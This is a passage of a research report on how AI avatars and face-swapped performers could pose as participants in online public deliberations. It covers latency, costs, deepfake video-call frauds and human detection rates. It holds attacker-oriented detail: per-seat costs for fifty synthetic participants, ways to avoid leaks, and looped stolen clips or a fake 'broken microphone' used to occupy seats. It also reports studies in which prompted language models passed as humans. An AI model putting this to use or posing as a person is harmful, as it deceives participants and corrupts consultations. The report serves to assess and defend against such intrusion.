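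Kravtsov and colleagues tested whether these movements depended on what the other person was saying. They predicted a listener's movement twice. The first prediction used the listener's own past movement and speech, together with the speaker's movement. The second also used the speaker's voice. If the errors of the two predictions are *E*₁ and *E*₂, the gain from the voice is ln(*E*₁/*E*₂). Extra inputs can reduce the error by chance, so the team subtracted the average gain measured in 100 trials with the speaker's track shifted in time.

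The gain, in ten-thousandths, was 0.72 for recorded human listeners and 0.57 for AVTR-1. Four avatar generators that received no sound from the other person scored between −0.22 and 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this measure, AVTR-1 therefore responds to speech about as much as a person does.

Even for real listeners, though, the speaker's voice reduced the error in predicting their movement by less than a hundredth of one percent. The method detects only linear relationships over delays of up to four seconds, so it probably misses a good deal. But generators that received no audio from the speaker also took most of the top places on older measures of listening. Generic attentive behaviour seems to be enough to pass for listening, particularly in a thumbnail.

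### Wan-Streamer, one model for everything

*Wan-Streamer v0.1*, published by Alibaba's Wan Team in June 2026, describes a system built on a single Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The Transformer takes in the other person's words, sound and video and produces the avatar's words, voice and picture, without a separate voice agent or a photograph to animate.

The model works in units of 160 milliseconds, or four frames, and runs on two graphics processors. In each unit, the first processor encodes the newest sound and video from the other person, adds them to the record of the conversation and predicts the next part of the reply as text. It passes the result to the second processor, which uses flow matching to generate the next 160 milliseconds of sound and picture. Meanwhile, the first processor decodes the previous unit and sends out the video. The model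 adds each generated unit to the record, so the avatar's next expression depends on its own last one as well as on the other person.

The second processor has to finish within 160 milliseconds or the picture stalls. It takes about 200 milliseconds to get from an incoming unit to the matching outgoing one.

Wan-Streamer learned to take turns without a hand-written rule, by training on conversations in which both sides' sound and video shared one timeline, including pauses, overlaps and interruptions. According to its developers, the model can therefore stop when somebody cuts in and start a remark without a prompt. It also processes the other person's video, so it can respond to a silent smile, unlike AVTR-1's motion model, which receives only sound.

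The first version produced a picture of 192 by 336 pixels. Two weeks later, *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) raised this to 640 by 368 with the same delay by splitting the work of generating the picture across a group of processors. That is probably enough for a group call, since four tiles side by side on a screen 1,920 pixels wide are each 480 pixels wide. *Video = World + Event Stream* (2026) describes the third version, in which the model also writes actions into its own script in brackets, such as frowning or picking up a mug.

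The evidence for speed is better than the evidence for realism. The team timed the system, but it judged how natural the avatar looked by inspecting conversations the system had generated. None of the three papers includes a test with viewers.

### Delay

People answer each other quickly. Linguists who have timed recorded conversations in many languages usually find an average gap between speakers of around 200 milliseconds.

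Kravtsov and colleagues measured the delay AVTR-1 adds between the first sound from the voice agent and the first frame in which the avatar speaks. Over ten exchanges with each service, the delay averaged 390 milliseconds with OpenAI's agent and 454 with Cartesia's. Of the 454 milliseconds, the sound spent 110 waiting for the next window to begin, 45 waiting behind silence that filled up the window, and 200 held as "future" sound before its turn to play. Drawing the face took the remaining 99.

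The researchers estimated the full delay at 1,757 milliseconds, or nearly 1.8 seconds, by adding published reference figures for the other stages to their own measurement of 454 milliseconds. The voice agent accounts for 1,090 milliseconds, of which 650 pass before the language model's first output. Sending audio and video back and forth takes another 213 milliseconds.

The Wan Team's total delay for Wan-Streamer is about 550 milliseconds, with 200 for the model and an assumed 350 for the network. Kravtsov and colleagues use a network delay of about 200 milliseconds in total to and from the user, which would reduce Wan-Streamer's total to about 400. A person who answered after 200 milliseconds over the same connection would also be heard after about 400. By that comparison, Wan-Streamer is about as fast as a person, and AVTR-1 is more than a second slower. However, the Wan Team measured how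 soon a new sound can affect the avatar's output, and the model may wait longer than that before it answers a question.

Other systems published this year take longer to start. *InteractiveAvatar* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of about 2.6 seconds before the first frame, including 1.6 seconds for a language model to produce the spoken reply. *OmniMate* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.5 seconds for a later system that generates voice and picture together.

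*BASE* (Yang, Jiang and Liao, 2026) attached one animated figure to five different voice systems and measured median delays of 1.3 to 3.0 seconds, with most of the delay coming from the voice system. The figure is a 3D character like one in a video game, so it would not pass as webcam video, but it did not have to be retrained when the voice system changed. AVTR-1's two voice agents suggest that the same holds for photographic avatars. If it does, every improvement in commercial voice agents improves those avatars too.

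A two-second delay would annoy a caller in a free conversation, but it would barely be noticeable on the Stanford platform. This is because an avatar can prepare its reply while waiting in the speaking queue, and many people take a second or two to begin when their turn comes.

### Ten people instead of two

When two people talk, the end of one person's sentence is usually a cue for the other to speak, but in a group of ten it could be a cue for any of the other nine, or for nobody.

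*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems as the fourth participant in a conversation with three simulated humans. In one part, the group played a word game whose rules determined who should speak next. The system had to work out whether its turn had come without hearing its name, and half the time the correct response was silence. The systems built for live conversation scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also did badly on questions about who had said what, with none scoring above 33%.

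People also find the timing hard. *AVCC* (2026), a study of recorded conversations between two or three people, asked volunteers to predict whether the current speaker was about to continue or give way. The average volunteer was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used only sound scored 66.5%, and one that also used video scored 67.9%. In three-person conversations, the better model identified the next speaker in 57.4% of speaker changes. The volunteers were outside observers, whereas someone taking part in a conversation has the advantage of knowing their own intentions.

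Voice agents are starting to join group discussions without being asked. *Jarvis* (2026) describes one that follows a discussion of a shared document and speaks up when the group misses or misstates a fact. This task is much narrower than debating AI policy for an afternoon.

The Stanford platform removes most of this difficulty, because its queue determines who speaks next and the enlarged picture shows who is talking. Knowing the speaker helps a great deal. Shih and colleagues kept only test conversations in which a text model could work out every speaker's name from a transcript with anonymous speaker labels, whereas the live systems had to tell the speakers apart by voice alone.

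The queue makes it easier for small groups to have the equal speaking time and civil discussion its designers wanted. But it also weakens security, because it lets a synthetic participant avoid the part of group conversation that live voice systems did worst in September 2026. The avatar's task is considerably harder if the organiser lets ten people talk freely and has a human moderator ask individuals unexpected follow-up questions.

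### Hours on camera

Video generators that build each new stretch on their own previous output tend to drift, because a small error in one second becomes part of the context for the next. After a while the face has changed. In *Avatar-Forever*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to recover from such errors. They damaged an early stretch of video, let the model continue from it for several steps so that the errors accumulated, and trained the model on the stretch that followed. The trained model generates 768 by 512 pixel video at 27 frames a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor.

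InteractiveAvatar has a visual memory for the same purpose. It stores the last few seconds in compressed form and a small set of key frames from earlier in the session. When a frame leaves the short-term store, it replaces one of the key frames if that would make the set more varied. In one test the avatar wore a watch, and only the version with the complete memory reliably kept the watch's shape and colour.

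OmniMate uses several reference pictures and a sample of the voice. Its designers tested it for 30, 60 and 240 seconds and found no significant loss of quality as length increased. However, extremely long replies sometimes dropped or repeated words, a fault that might never appear in a 45-second turn.

AVTR-1 avoids most of the problem because it redraws the same photograph for every frame. Its record of a session takes up 0.64 megabytes and does not grow, so, judging by the design, the face should look the same in the third hour as in the third minute. However, the conversations in the team's evaluation lasted two to six minutes, and none of the tests described here came near three hours.

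A synthetic figure's body can still drift out of position. In the 3D system of Yang and colleagues, the figure's hips were 13.5 centimetres from their starting point after 80 seconds, compared with 6.1 centimetres for a recorded person. A correction that pulls the figure back towards its first stance reduced this to 8.5 centimetres. A webcam view of only the head and shoulders against a fixed photograph would hide much of this drift.

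Interruptions are largely solved for two people but less so for a group. AVTR-1 falls silent in under 400 milliseconds on average after the voice agent's signal, and Yang and colleagues' system cancels its reply 0.28 seconds after the other person starts to speak. But Yang and colleagues' system reacts to any voice on the microphone. Its designers say that open environments would need echo cancellation or a way to recognise who is speaking. A stray remark could cut it off in a free discussion among ten people, though this would rarely happen on a platform where one person speaks at a time.

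An avatar's memory of the discussion depends on its language model, not on the video generation. Two hours of talk at 150 words a minute come to about 18,000 words, which a current language model can process at once. An avatar that receives a labelled transcript could therefore refer back to an earlier remark more accurately than most human participants. Nobody seems to have published a test of a photographic avatar doing this over a whole afternoon, but the necessary components already exist.

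### What a synthetic seat costs

None of these papers gives a price, so any estimate needs assumptions. Suppose renting a suitable graphics processor costs $4 an hour, using a voice agent costs $5 an hour, and a performer earns $15 an hour, the same wage as in the earlier example of paid participants. Suppose also that the face swap needs one processor, since LivePortrait's drawing stage already runs in real time on one gaming card as part of AVTR-1.

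The table gives the cost of a three-hour session at those rates.

| Kind of seat | What one seat needs | One seat | Fifty seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | One performer, one processor | $57 | $2,850 |
| AVTR-1 avatar | One processor, one voice agent | $27 | $1,350 |
| Wan-Streamer v0.1 avatar | Two processors | $24 | $1,200 |
| Wan-Streamer v0.2 avatar | Five processors (assumed) | $60 | $3,000 |

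The last row is the least certain because the Wan Team does not give the number of processors in the group that draws the larger picture. The Wan-Streamer papers don't mention a public release of the model, so outsiders may not be able to run it at any price. AVTR-1 is available to everybody, and someone who already owns a suitable gaming card would pay roughly $15 for the session, which covers the voice agent and about ten cents of electricity. If processor rents were twice as high, the AVTR-1 seat would cost $39 and the face swap $69, so the avatar would still be cheaper.

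A person who attends under their own face costs $45 for the three hours, $12 less than the same person using a face swap. The extra $12 isn't worth paying just to fill seats, but it is when the performer has to resemble a particular invitee or return on another day as somebody else.

Avatars cost about half as much as face-swapped performers and require far fewer people. Fifty face-swapped participants who all join in the discussion need fifty performers, all of whom know about the scheme. If each had a 2% chance of talking about it, the chance that at least one did would be about 64%. With avatars, five supervisors could each watch ten seats and step in when something went wrong. The chance of a leak would then fall to about 10%, and the supervisors' wages would add only $4.50 per seat. This arrangement can work with imperfect avatars as long as they seldom need help, which is easier to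 achieve when participants queue for 45-second turns.

In a meeting of 300, 50 synthetic participants who all opposed a measure would lower support for it from 79.6% to about 66%. In a national poll with 202 participants, they would be about a quarter of the sample.

An attacker would still need about 34,000 phone numbers to get 50 of 436 seats under the method Taiwan's digital ministry used. Even at $1 each, the numbers would cost 25 times as much as the avatars. Where anyone can sign up, the attacker doesn't need the numbers, and the avatar, at about $27, becomes most of the cost of a seat.

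## Fraud cases on live video calls

Criminals have already stolen large sums by using false faces on video calls. Police accounts of these crimes are some of the best evidence of how people react to a false face they aren't expecting. The cases vary in how relevant they are to a consultation, because some of the faces had a live operator behind them and others were recordings, which cannot answer questions in a discussion group.

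### The Arup call in Hong Kong

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email from someone posing as the firm's UK-based chief financial officer. The sender invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions, where everyone he saw was an impersonation. Within about a week he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the UK head office, and Arup later confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

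Accounts of the case differ on whether the false colleagues talked with him. Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent of police, told reporters that the criminals had recorded the videos beforehand and that the victim had no dialogue with anyone on screen, as Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that February. In June, the security secretary repeated this in a written answer to a legislator (Hong Kong government, *LCQ9*). Investigators believed that the criminals had made the meeting from video clips and voice recordings of the executive that they had found online. Once the false executive had given his instructions, they ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

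The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the "CFO" spent most of the meeting telling the employee where to send money and then left in a hurry, which is consistent with a recording. The newspaper also mentioned one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff. The secretary's answer covers only the group meeting, so somebody may have performed the other calls live.

The secretary did not say how long the Arup meeting lasted, but he said a similar one lasted nearly 30 minutes. In that video conference, on 20 May 2024, a fake chief financial officer told an employee of a trading company to transfer nearly HK$4 million (about US$510,000). The police believed that the criminals had altered public videos of the real executive and played them during the call.

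Both employees were listening to a superior give orders, when people normally say little. The Hong Kong police advise anyone in doubt to ask the caller to turn their head or answer questions about things the real person would know. A recording would fail either test. In a consultation, a moderator who asks each participant one unexpected question would stop the method used to steal US$25.6 million from Arup.

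### Two calls in Singapore

The next well-documented case began on 24 March 2025, when a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as his chief financial officer, telling him to attend a video conference about restructuring the business. A supposed lawyer then had him sign a non-disclosure agreement, which gave him a reason not to consult colleagues. The criminals moved the meeting forward a day to 25 March, and on Zoom he saw deepfakes of the company's chief executive and others. The next day he transferred more than US$499,000.

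He realised what had happened on 27 March, when the criminals asked for another US$1.4 million. He called his bank, HSBC, which alerted the police. By then more than US$494,000 had gone to accounts in Hong Kong, where police froze all of it the following day. Officers in Singapore seized the remaining US$5,000 or so. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), the source for this account, does not give the length of the call or specify whether the faces were live, so the case is not evidence that a synthetic executive can hold a conversation.

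Less than two weeks before the call, the Singapore Police Force (2025) had issued a joint advisory on such scams, with pictures showing signs of manipulated audio and video, but the finance director may not have seen it.

In a more ambitious case that Singapore police described in May 2026, victims received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet, who invited them to a Zoom conference with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials from Singapore and abroad. One man transferred at least S$4.9 million, according to Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026). The police released footage of the call. ASEAN TechSec's *Singapore Police detail deepfake Zoom scam impersonating senior government officials* reports that the police called it a fabrication and said deepfake software had edited some portions. That wording suggests prepared material more than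 a live performance, though it does not rule out a mixture.

### Thirty identities in Murcia

The closest known parallel to a false participant in a consultation is a Spanish case. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) reported on 11 August that the national police had arrested a man in Murcia. He had allegedly posed as 30 different people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates, which work as legally recognised electronic signatures in Spain and other EU countries. The security company he targeted, which was authorised to issue the certificates, required applicants to show their face and an identity document in a live video session.

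According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), the suspect used deepfake software, altered photographs and forged documents. He also built a lighting rig to imitate the documents' security features, presumably the ones that change appearance when tilted. He hid his location with VPNs. Police seized an encrypted laptop, phones and storage devices, and found that he had used 24 devices with more than 320 phone lines, many of them in the names of people whose identities he had stolen.

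During one of the sessions, the software failed. The video lagged for a fraction of a second and his own face appeared on the verification camera, according to the newsletter This Week in Fintech. The Murcia case therefore involved live face swapping, unlike the Arup case.

The police do not seem to have published how long the sessions lasted, whether a person or a program checked them, or what the suspect did with any certificates. It is also unclear how many he obtained. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Identity Fraud Uncovered in Spain* (2026) reports that he succeeded several times, but it is a machine-written summary and therefore weak evidence. He made 38 attempts for 30 people, so he must have tried some identities more than once, perhaps because the first attempt failed.

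The certificate company was checking eligibility, and a living person was present in all 38 sessions, so a perfect test of human presence would have passed every one. The suspect's equipment would also have defeated some of the simpler ways of detecting one person behind many accounts. For example, the Stanford platform's device records might not show an obvious pattern if one operator used 24 devices and a VPN.

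The phone lines would have helped him less, since 320 numbers would have drawn about two invitations in Taiwan's text-message lottery. But with open sign-up, he could have applied under 30 different names, and he already had the documents to pass an identity check for each.

He held his certificate sessions one after another, but the small groups in a deliberation all meet at once, so he could not have filled 30 seats himself. An organiser who checks passports on video a week before the event uses the same kind of procedure as the certificate company, and one skilled operator could pass it under many names. On the day, the operator would need other performers for most of the seats, or autonomous avatars with the faces from the passport checks. A second check during the meeting, at the same moment for everybody, would stop the operator from taking the checks one at a time.

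The glitch also allows a rough guess about longer calls. If each of the 38 sessions lasted ten minutes and only one glitch exposed him, that is one exposure in about six hours and twenty minutes on camera. If such glitches happen at random at that rate, an operator in a three-hour meeting has a 38% chance of at least one, and the chance that at least one of five such operators is exposed is about 91%. Because the estimated rate rests on a single event, the true rate could be five times as high or a small fraction of it.

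The risk of detection would probably be lower in a real meeting, for two reasons. The certificate checker was examining a single face, while people in a group of ten mostly look at whoever is speaking. Also, an autonomous avatar has no real face behind it, so a fault would produce a frozen or distorted picture, which a poor connection can also cause.

### FaceStealer and the replayed webcam clips

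On 12 November 2026 the FBI warned the cryptocurrency industry and open-source programmers about a North Korean operation it calls FaceStealer. The hackers have stolen more than $400 million in 18 months with fake video meetings, according to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026). Most of the faces in those meetings are recordings of real people, not live or synthetic video.

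Each theft starts with a person whose computer the hackers already control. They take over that person's account on Telegram or a similar service, read the old messages, and write to a contact suggesting a call to catch up or discuss an investment. Shortly before the call, they send a link that looks like a Zoom or Teams address but leads to a copy of the program on their own server.

When the contact joins, the hackers play a webcam clip they secretly recorded while the first victim was waiting for a call to start. They often add clips of other people to make it look like a group call. Then, posing as the friend, they send a direct message saying that the others can't hear the contact properly and offering a fix, such as an update to install or some code to paste. The fix is malware, and the fake meeting has been recording the contact's webcam from the start, so the hackers come away with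 a new clip and a new list of contacts. In several cases they waited months, or more than a year, for a victim's cryptocurrency balance to grow before taking it.

The FBI has seized over 900 of these clips. It said that the hackers have begun to make deepfakes of well-known people in the industry from public photos and videos, but that the scheme still relies overwhelmingly on stolen footage. FaceStealer is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do, because one of the most lucrative known frauds on video calls has needed very little AI to produce its faces.

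The hackers' meeting software would be no use against a consultation, since the organiser runs the platform, but their footage might be. It shows real people sitting quietly in front of a webcam, which is what most participants in a group of ten do most of the time. An attacker could replace the camera feed with a looped clip of somebody listening and occupy a silent seat for an hour with nobody there. A deepfake detector would have no generated face to find. The attacker would still have to fill in the surveys, which takes a few minutes.

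The FaceStealer hackers avoid speaking by blaming the target's sound, and an impostor in a consultation could similarly type that their microphone is broken. Genuine participants have this problem often enough that an organiser can't eject everyone who reports it. Calling the participant's registered number, or asking them to wave at the camera, would resolve most of these cases.

### Job interviews under a false face

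A remote job interview is more like a small-group discussion than a call from the boss is, because the interviewer has usually never met the applicant, expects a conversation and asks questions the applicant can't fully prepare for. In 2022 the FBI warned that complaints about applicants who used deepfakes and stolen personal information to seek remote work were increasing. Many of the jobs were in programming and other computing work, and some gave access to customers' personal information or company databases, according to the FBI's *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions*.

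Some complainants noticed that the applicant's lips did not quite match the voice, or that they heard a cough or sneeze but did not see it. These faults come from performing live, and a recording made in advance could have avoided them.

The notice is evidence that people were attempting live impersonation in front of attentive strangers four years ago. It is poor evidence of how often they succeeded, because employers complain about the applicants they catch. The same faults might not appear now. AVTR-1, for example, generates its lip movements from the voice.

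### How common such calls are

The FBI's figures for 2025 are the best-known official count of fraud involving AI, but they include much more than video calls. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the public reports online crime, received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land gives the totals for all complaints as 1,008,597 and $20.877 billion, so those mentioning AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

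Scammers could use AI to create fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents or videos of celebrities or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million, and many of them rely on videos of celebrities endorsing a product. The published totals don't separate live calls from other scams.

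A complaint that mentions AI also doesn't establish that anyone used it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the investment losses "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, which is too strong for a count of what complainants reported. The FBI thinks the totals may be too low, since victims may not know AI was involved. But victims can also suspect AI when it wasn't used. Somebody who saw a friend's face in a FaceStealer meeting and later learned the friend was never there would naturally blame a deepfake, when the hackers had probably played a stolen clip.

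In Singapore, scams in which somebody posed as a government official rose from 1,504 cases in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025, with losses of about S$242.9 million, according to police figures quoted in VegOut's *Inside the deepfake Zoom “boardroom” that cost a Singapore businessman S$4.9 million*. The category covers impersonation by any means, including ordinary phone calls, so the rise doesn't show that deepfakes became more common.

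### Where a deliberation is easier to deceive, and where it is harder

Arup's fake executive had to resemble someone whose face and voice the employee might know, but an intruder in a deliberation can be any plausible stranger, so the other participants have no original to compare them with. Strangers with synthetic faces have already won people's trust. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. Victims first received a text from a woman who had supposedly added the wrong number, then saw her on video calls with an AI-generated face. The ring took more than $46 million through a fake cryptocurrency platform.

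Those victims had to trust the woman enough to hand over their savings. The other members of a discussion group have much less reason to be suspicious, since nobody is asking them for anything, and an avatar only has to seem unremarkable to them.

A deliberation is harder for a fake participant to get through than these calls were, because it lasts longer and includes more real people. The Arup meeting involved no conversation, and the trading company's call, the only one whose length the authorities gave, lasted nearly 30 minutes. The Arup employee was also the only real person in the meeting, so there was nobody to compare doubts with. In a deliberation, genuine participants would normally be the majority and would spend hours with the intruder. The Stanford platform's short turns and optional cameras partly reduce this advantage.

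The cases also differ in how the deception came out:

| Case | Faces on screen | What exposed it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | Recorded | The employee checked with head office | US$25.6 million |
| Singapore company, March 2025 | Deepfakes, live or recorded unknown | A second demand for money | US$499,000, nearly all recovered |
| Murcia, arrest reported August 2026 | Live face swap | A glitch showed the operator's face | No figure published |
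| FaceStealer, 2025–2026 | Mostly stolen recordings | Often a later theft or a hijacked account | More than $400 million |

Only in Murcia did the video image reveal the fraud. In the other cases, the victims found out by checking a payment or losing money. A false participant in a consultation causes no financial loss that would alert anyone. The organiser would have to look for the fraud, and the platform's records are mostly too sparse to support a search months later.

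People have used false faces for small sums, which weakens the usual argument that nobody would go to this trouble for one seat in a discussion when the same skills can bring in millions. According to the Hong Kong government, a syndicate allegedly used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The loans came to HK$200,000 and the police arrested nine people, or less than US$3,000 per person arrested. The argument probably does explain why criminals who live by fraud have left consultations alone.

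A false seat would also benefit someone other than a thief. A company that expects a rule to cost it $10 million a year would recover the $1,350 cost of fifty avatar seats many times over if they reduced the chance of the rule by a tenth of one percent. The company would also have to consider the cost of getting the invitations and the damage if the scheme were exposed. The risk of exposure is likely to be the larger deterrent for an established company, but it deters an anonymous group or a hostile government much less.

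### No documented case in a consultation

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a synthetic participant in a live deliberation, focus group or public hearing. The closest cases are the fake respondents in written consultations and the video call frauds described in this section.

The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no false participant has ever joined a deliberation. If organisers had a 5% chance of discovering and publicising each intrusion, there would be a 36% chance that the public had heard of none after 20 intrusions. Organisers also have a reason to keep quiet, because an admission would cast doubt on their results.

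Even so, the more likely explanation for now is that few or no cases have occurred. Online deliberations are still rare, most are only advisory, and software that lets an avatar hold a conversation on a single gaming graphics card became public only this year. Before then, anyone who wanted to distort a consultation could submit forms for a fraction of a cent each. Because this reasoning rests on motive and price, it is weak evidence of whether other participants would have noticed an avatar.

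## How well people recognise a synthetic participant

In an online deliberation, the other group members and any moderators or helpers have to spot a synthetic participant. Several experiments from the past year tested how well people tell real faces, voices and conversation from generated ones. Most used recordings or text, and none recreated a group of ten strangers on video.

### Recorded clips

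In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (February 2026), Chen and Goh showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 four short clips of public figures speaking, two real and two deepfakes. The viewers correctly identified 79% of the real clips and 72% of the deepfakes. They were equally confident about both, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale.

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, September 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 24 people each watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds and judged whether each showed a particular named person. Nobody told them that the study was about deepfakes. They accepted 26.68% of the manipulated clips as the named person and rejected 11.78% of the genuine ones. The manipulated clips included some real footage of lookalikes, which rarely fooled anyone. Without the lookalikes, viewers accepted 29.63% of the fakes. The experiment also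 recorded viewers' brain activity and eye movements, and neither differed measurably between real clips and deepfakes.

Knowing the person's face did not help viewers spot deepfakes. They accepted 32% of the deepfakes of celebrities they knew well and 20% of those of actors they had seen only in a short introductory video. But they also rejected 28% of the genuine clips of the actors. Organisers' staff who had met a participant once, at a passport check a week earlier, would be in a similar position to viewers judging the actors when deciding whether the same person had turned up.

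People have similar trouble with voices. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game in which about half the recordings were fake. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. Part of the drop may be due to the recordings, since some of the real ones in the new game came from a collection that did not exist in 2021.

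Unlike participants in a meeting, these viewers and listeners could not ask questions. Live software also has less time to correct faults than someone editing a clip for YouTube. For both reasons, people might do better in a meeting than in these experiments.

However, Chen and Goh's viewers knew they were looking for fakes, whereas a member of a discussion group is thinking about the topic. In a study described in PsyPost's *experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, 78.4% of the people warned about deepfakes failed to identify the manipulated video. Participants were more likely to pick a genuine video as the fake than to pick the deepfake. The researchers concluded that people who come across a deepfake during normal browsing are unlikely to notice anything unusual.

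### Text conversation

The best-known test of whether people can recognise a machine by talking to it is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in PNAS in May, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 three-party games of up to five minutes with students and paid online participants. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. These results depended on instructing the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When GPT-4.5 was told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of its games.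 An attacker could easily write the longer instructions.

These models are now old. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, so they used GPT-5, released in August 2025. Interrogators took it for the human in 59% of games.

Newer studies are closer to a deliberation because they involve groups. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents among the members of live text groups. Afterwards, 786 participants made 1,572 judgments about whether their teammates were human and did no better than chance. The conversations contained reliable differences that software could use to tell the AI agents from the people. But the participants went by how fast, fluent or scripted a teammate seemed, which had little to do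 with whether it was human.

In a smaller experiment, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. The agents ran on small, freely available models and wrote messages more than three times as long as the humans' messages. The people's accuracy was 72%, but half of the participants they labelled human were AI, and they missed about a third of the real humans. At those error rates, labelling everyone an AI would be just as accurate.

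### Voices and live avatars

An autonomous avatar also needs a convincing voice and face, and in 2025 synthetic voices were much easier to recognise than machine-written text. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking to nine commercial and open voice systems for 20 to 60 seconds, then asked 397 listeners to decide whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the machines to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

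The machines sounded artificial because their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly breathed, although they remembered what had been said and stayed on the subject. Li and colleagues finished collecting these judgments in September 2025, so voice systems have had more than a year to improve. The researchers also evened out the pauses between speakers, which removed slow replies as a clue, much as the speaking queue on the Stanford platform does.

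Avatars' faces seem less human-like than their voices. *UUBench* (2026) rated nine interactive avatar systems in November, and all nine scored higher for human-like speech than for human-like visible behaviour. The four open-source systems all scored about 1.92 for voice and between −1.24 and −0.30 for visible behaviour. Their movements could be smooth and still look wrong for the conversation. The best closed system scored 1.94 for visible behaviour, so not all avatars share this weakness.

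*Duo* (2026) describes a system that generates voice and picture together. In 30 test conversations, evaluators checked six properties of each reply, such as whether the speech was intelligible and the face stayed the same, and 168 of the 180 checks passed. Most failures were in replies to jokes and odd remarks, or in replies that depended on combining the user's words with their facial expression. Nobody asked the evaluators whether they would have taken the avatar for a person.

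No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can spot a photorealistic avatar or a face swap in a live group call. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) comes closest in design. It proposes a nonverbal Turing test in which people push an interactive character to its limits, and it includes a first trial of whether such characters can convince people that a human is operating them. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) recorded 72 sessions with live face swaps, but it tested automated liveness checks, not human judges.

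Any estimate of how well people recognise live avatars is a guess from what is known about text, voice and visible behaviour separately. Text no longer reveals that a participant is a machine, and the voice may or may not. The visible behaviour of most systems probably would if somebody watched closely in a one-to-one conversation, but in a deliberation an avatar appears mostly as a thumbnail, where that behaviour is harder to see.

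### Ten synthetic participants among 500

People err far more often than the test in the earlier example, which was wrong 5% of the time, so false rejections are a bigger problem with human judges. Suppose that 10 of 500 participants are synthetic and moderators judge all 500 as accurately as Chen and Goh's viewers judged their clips. The moderators would flag 72% of the synthetic participants, or about 7. They would also flag 21% of the 490 real people, or about 103, so roughly one flag in fifteen would be right.

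Other rates from these experiments give similar results. With the overall rates from Arisoy and colleagues, the moderators would flag about 7 fakes and 58 real people, and one flag in nine would be correct. If they did as well as the viewers who had met the actors only briefly, they would flag 8 fakes and 138 real people.

Moderators in a real meeting would probably flag far fewer people, because they would not expect half the faces to be fake, but they would also miss more of the synthetic participants. In a meeting of about 500 real people and ten fakes, moderators who flagged 2% of the real people and 20% of the fakes would catch two fakes, miss eight and wrongly flag about ten real people.

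For half of their flags to be right, moderators who caught 72% of the fakes could wrongly flag only about 1.5% of real participants. Chen and Goh's viewers mistook real people for fakes at 14 times that rate.

An organiser who removed everybody with a flag would therefore lose about a fifth of the genuine participants to get rid of seven fakes.

The organiser could not reliably tell from the number of flags whether there had been an intrusion either. With no synthetic participants, moderators with Chen and Goh's error rates would flag about 105 of the 500, with chance variation of about nine either way. With ten synthetic participants, they would flag about 110. A large attack would be easier to detect: if 50 of 300 participants were synthetic, the expected number of flags would rise from 63 to 88, well beyond chance variation. But the organiser would have to know how often moderators wrongly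 flag real people in that kind of meeting, and nobody has measured that.

### Who gets wrongly suspected

These errors would probably mostly affect people who look or sound unusual on a video call. The direct evidence is thin, because no experiment seems to have compared how often people suspect different groups of real participants in a live meeting. But several studies show which clues mislead people.

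Production quality was the least reliable clue in Chen and Goh's study. Viewers who said they relied on it correctly identified only 41% of the real clips, worse than guessing. Those who relied on the background and surroundings correctly identified about 55%. Viewers could name several clues for each clip, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one clue. Still, a participant's cheap webcam or blurred background produces many such misleading clues. Background blur often cuts into hair and ears, and a face swap can leave similar faults at the edge of the face.

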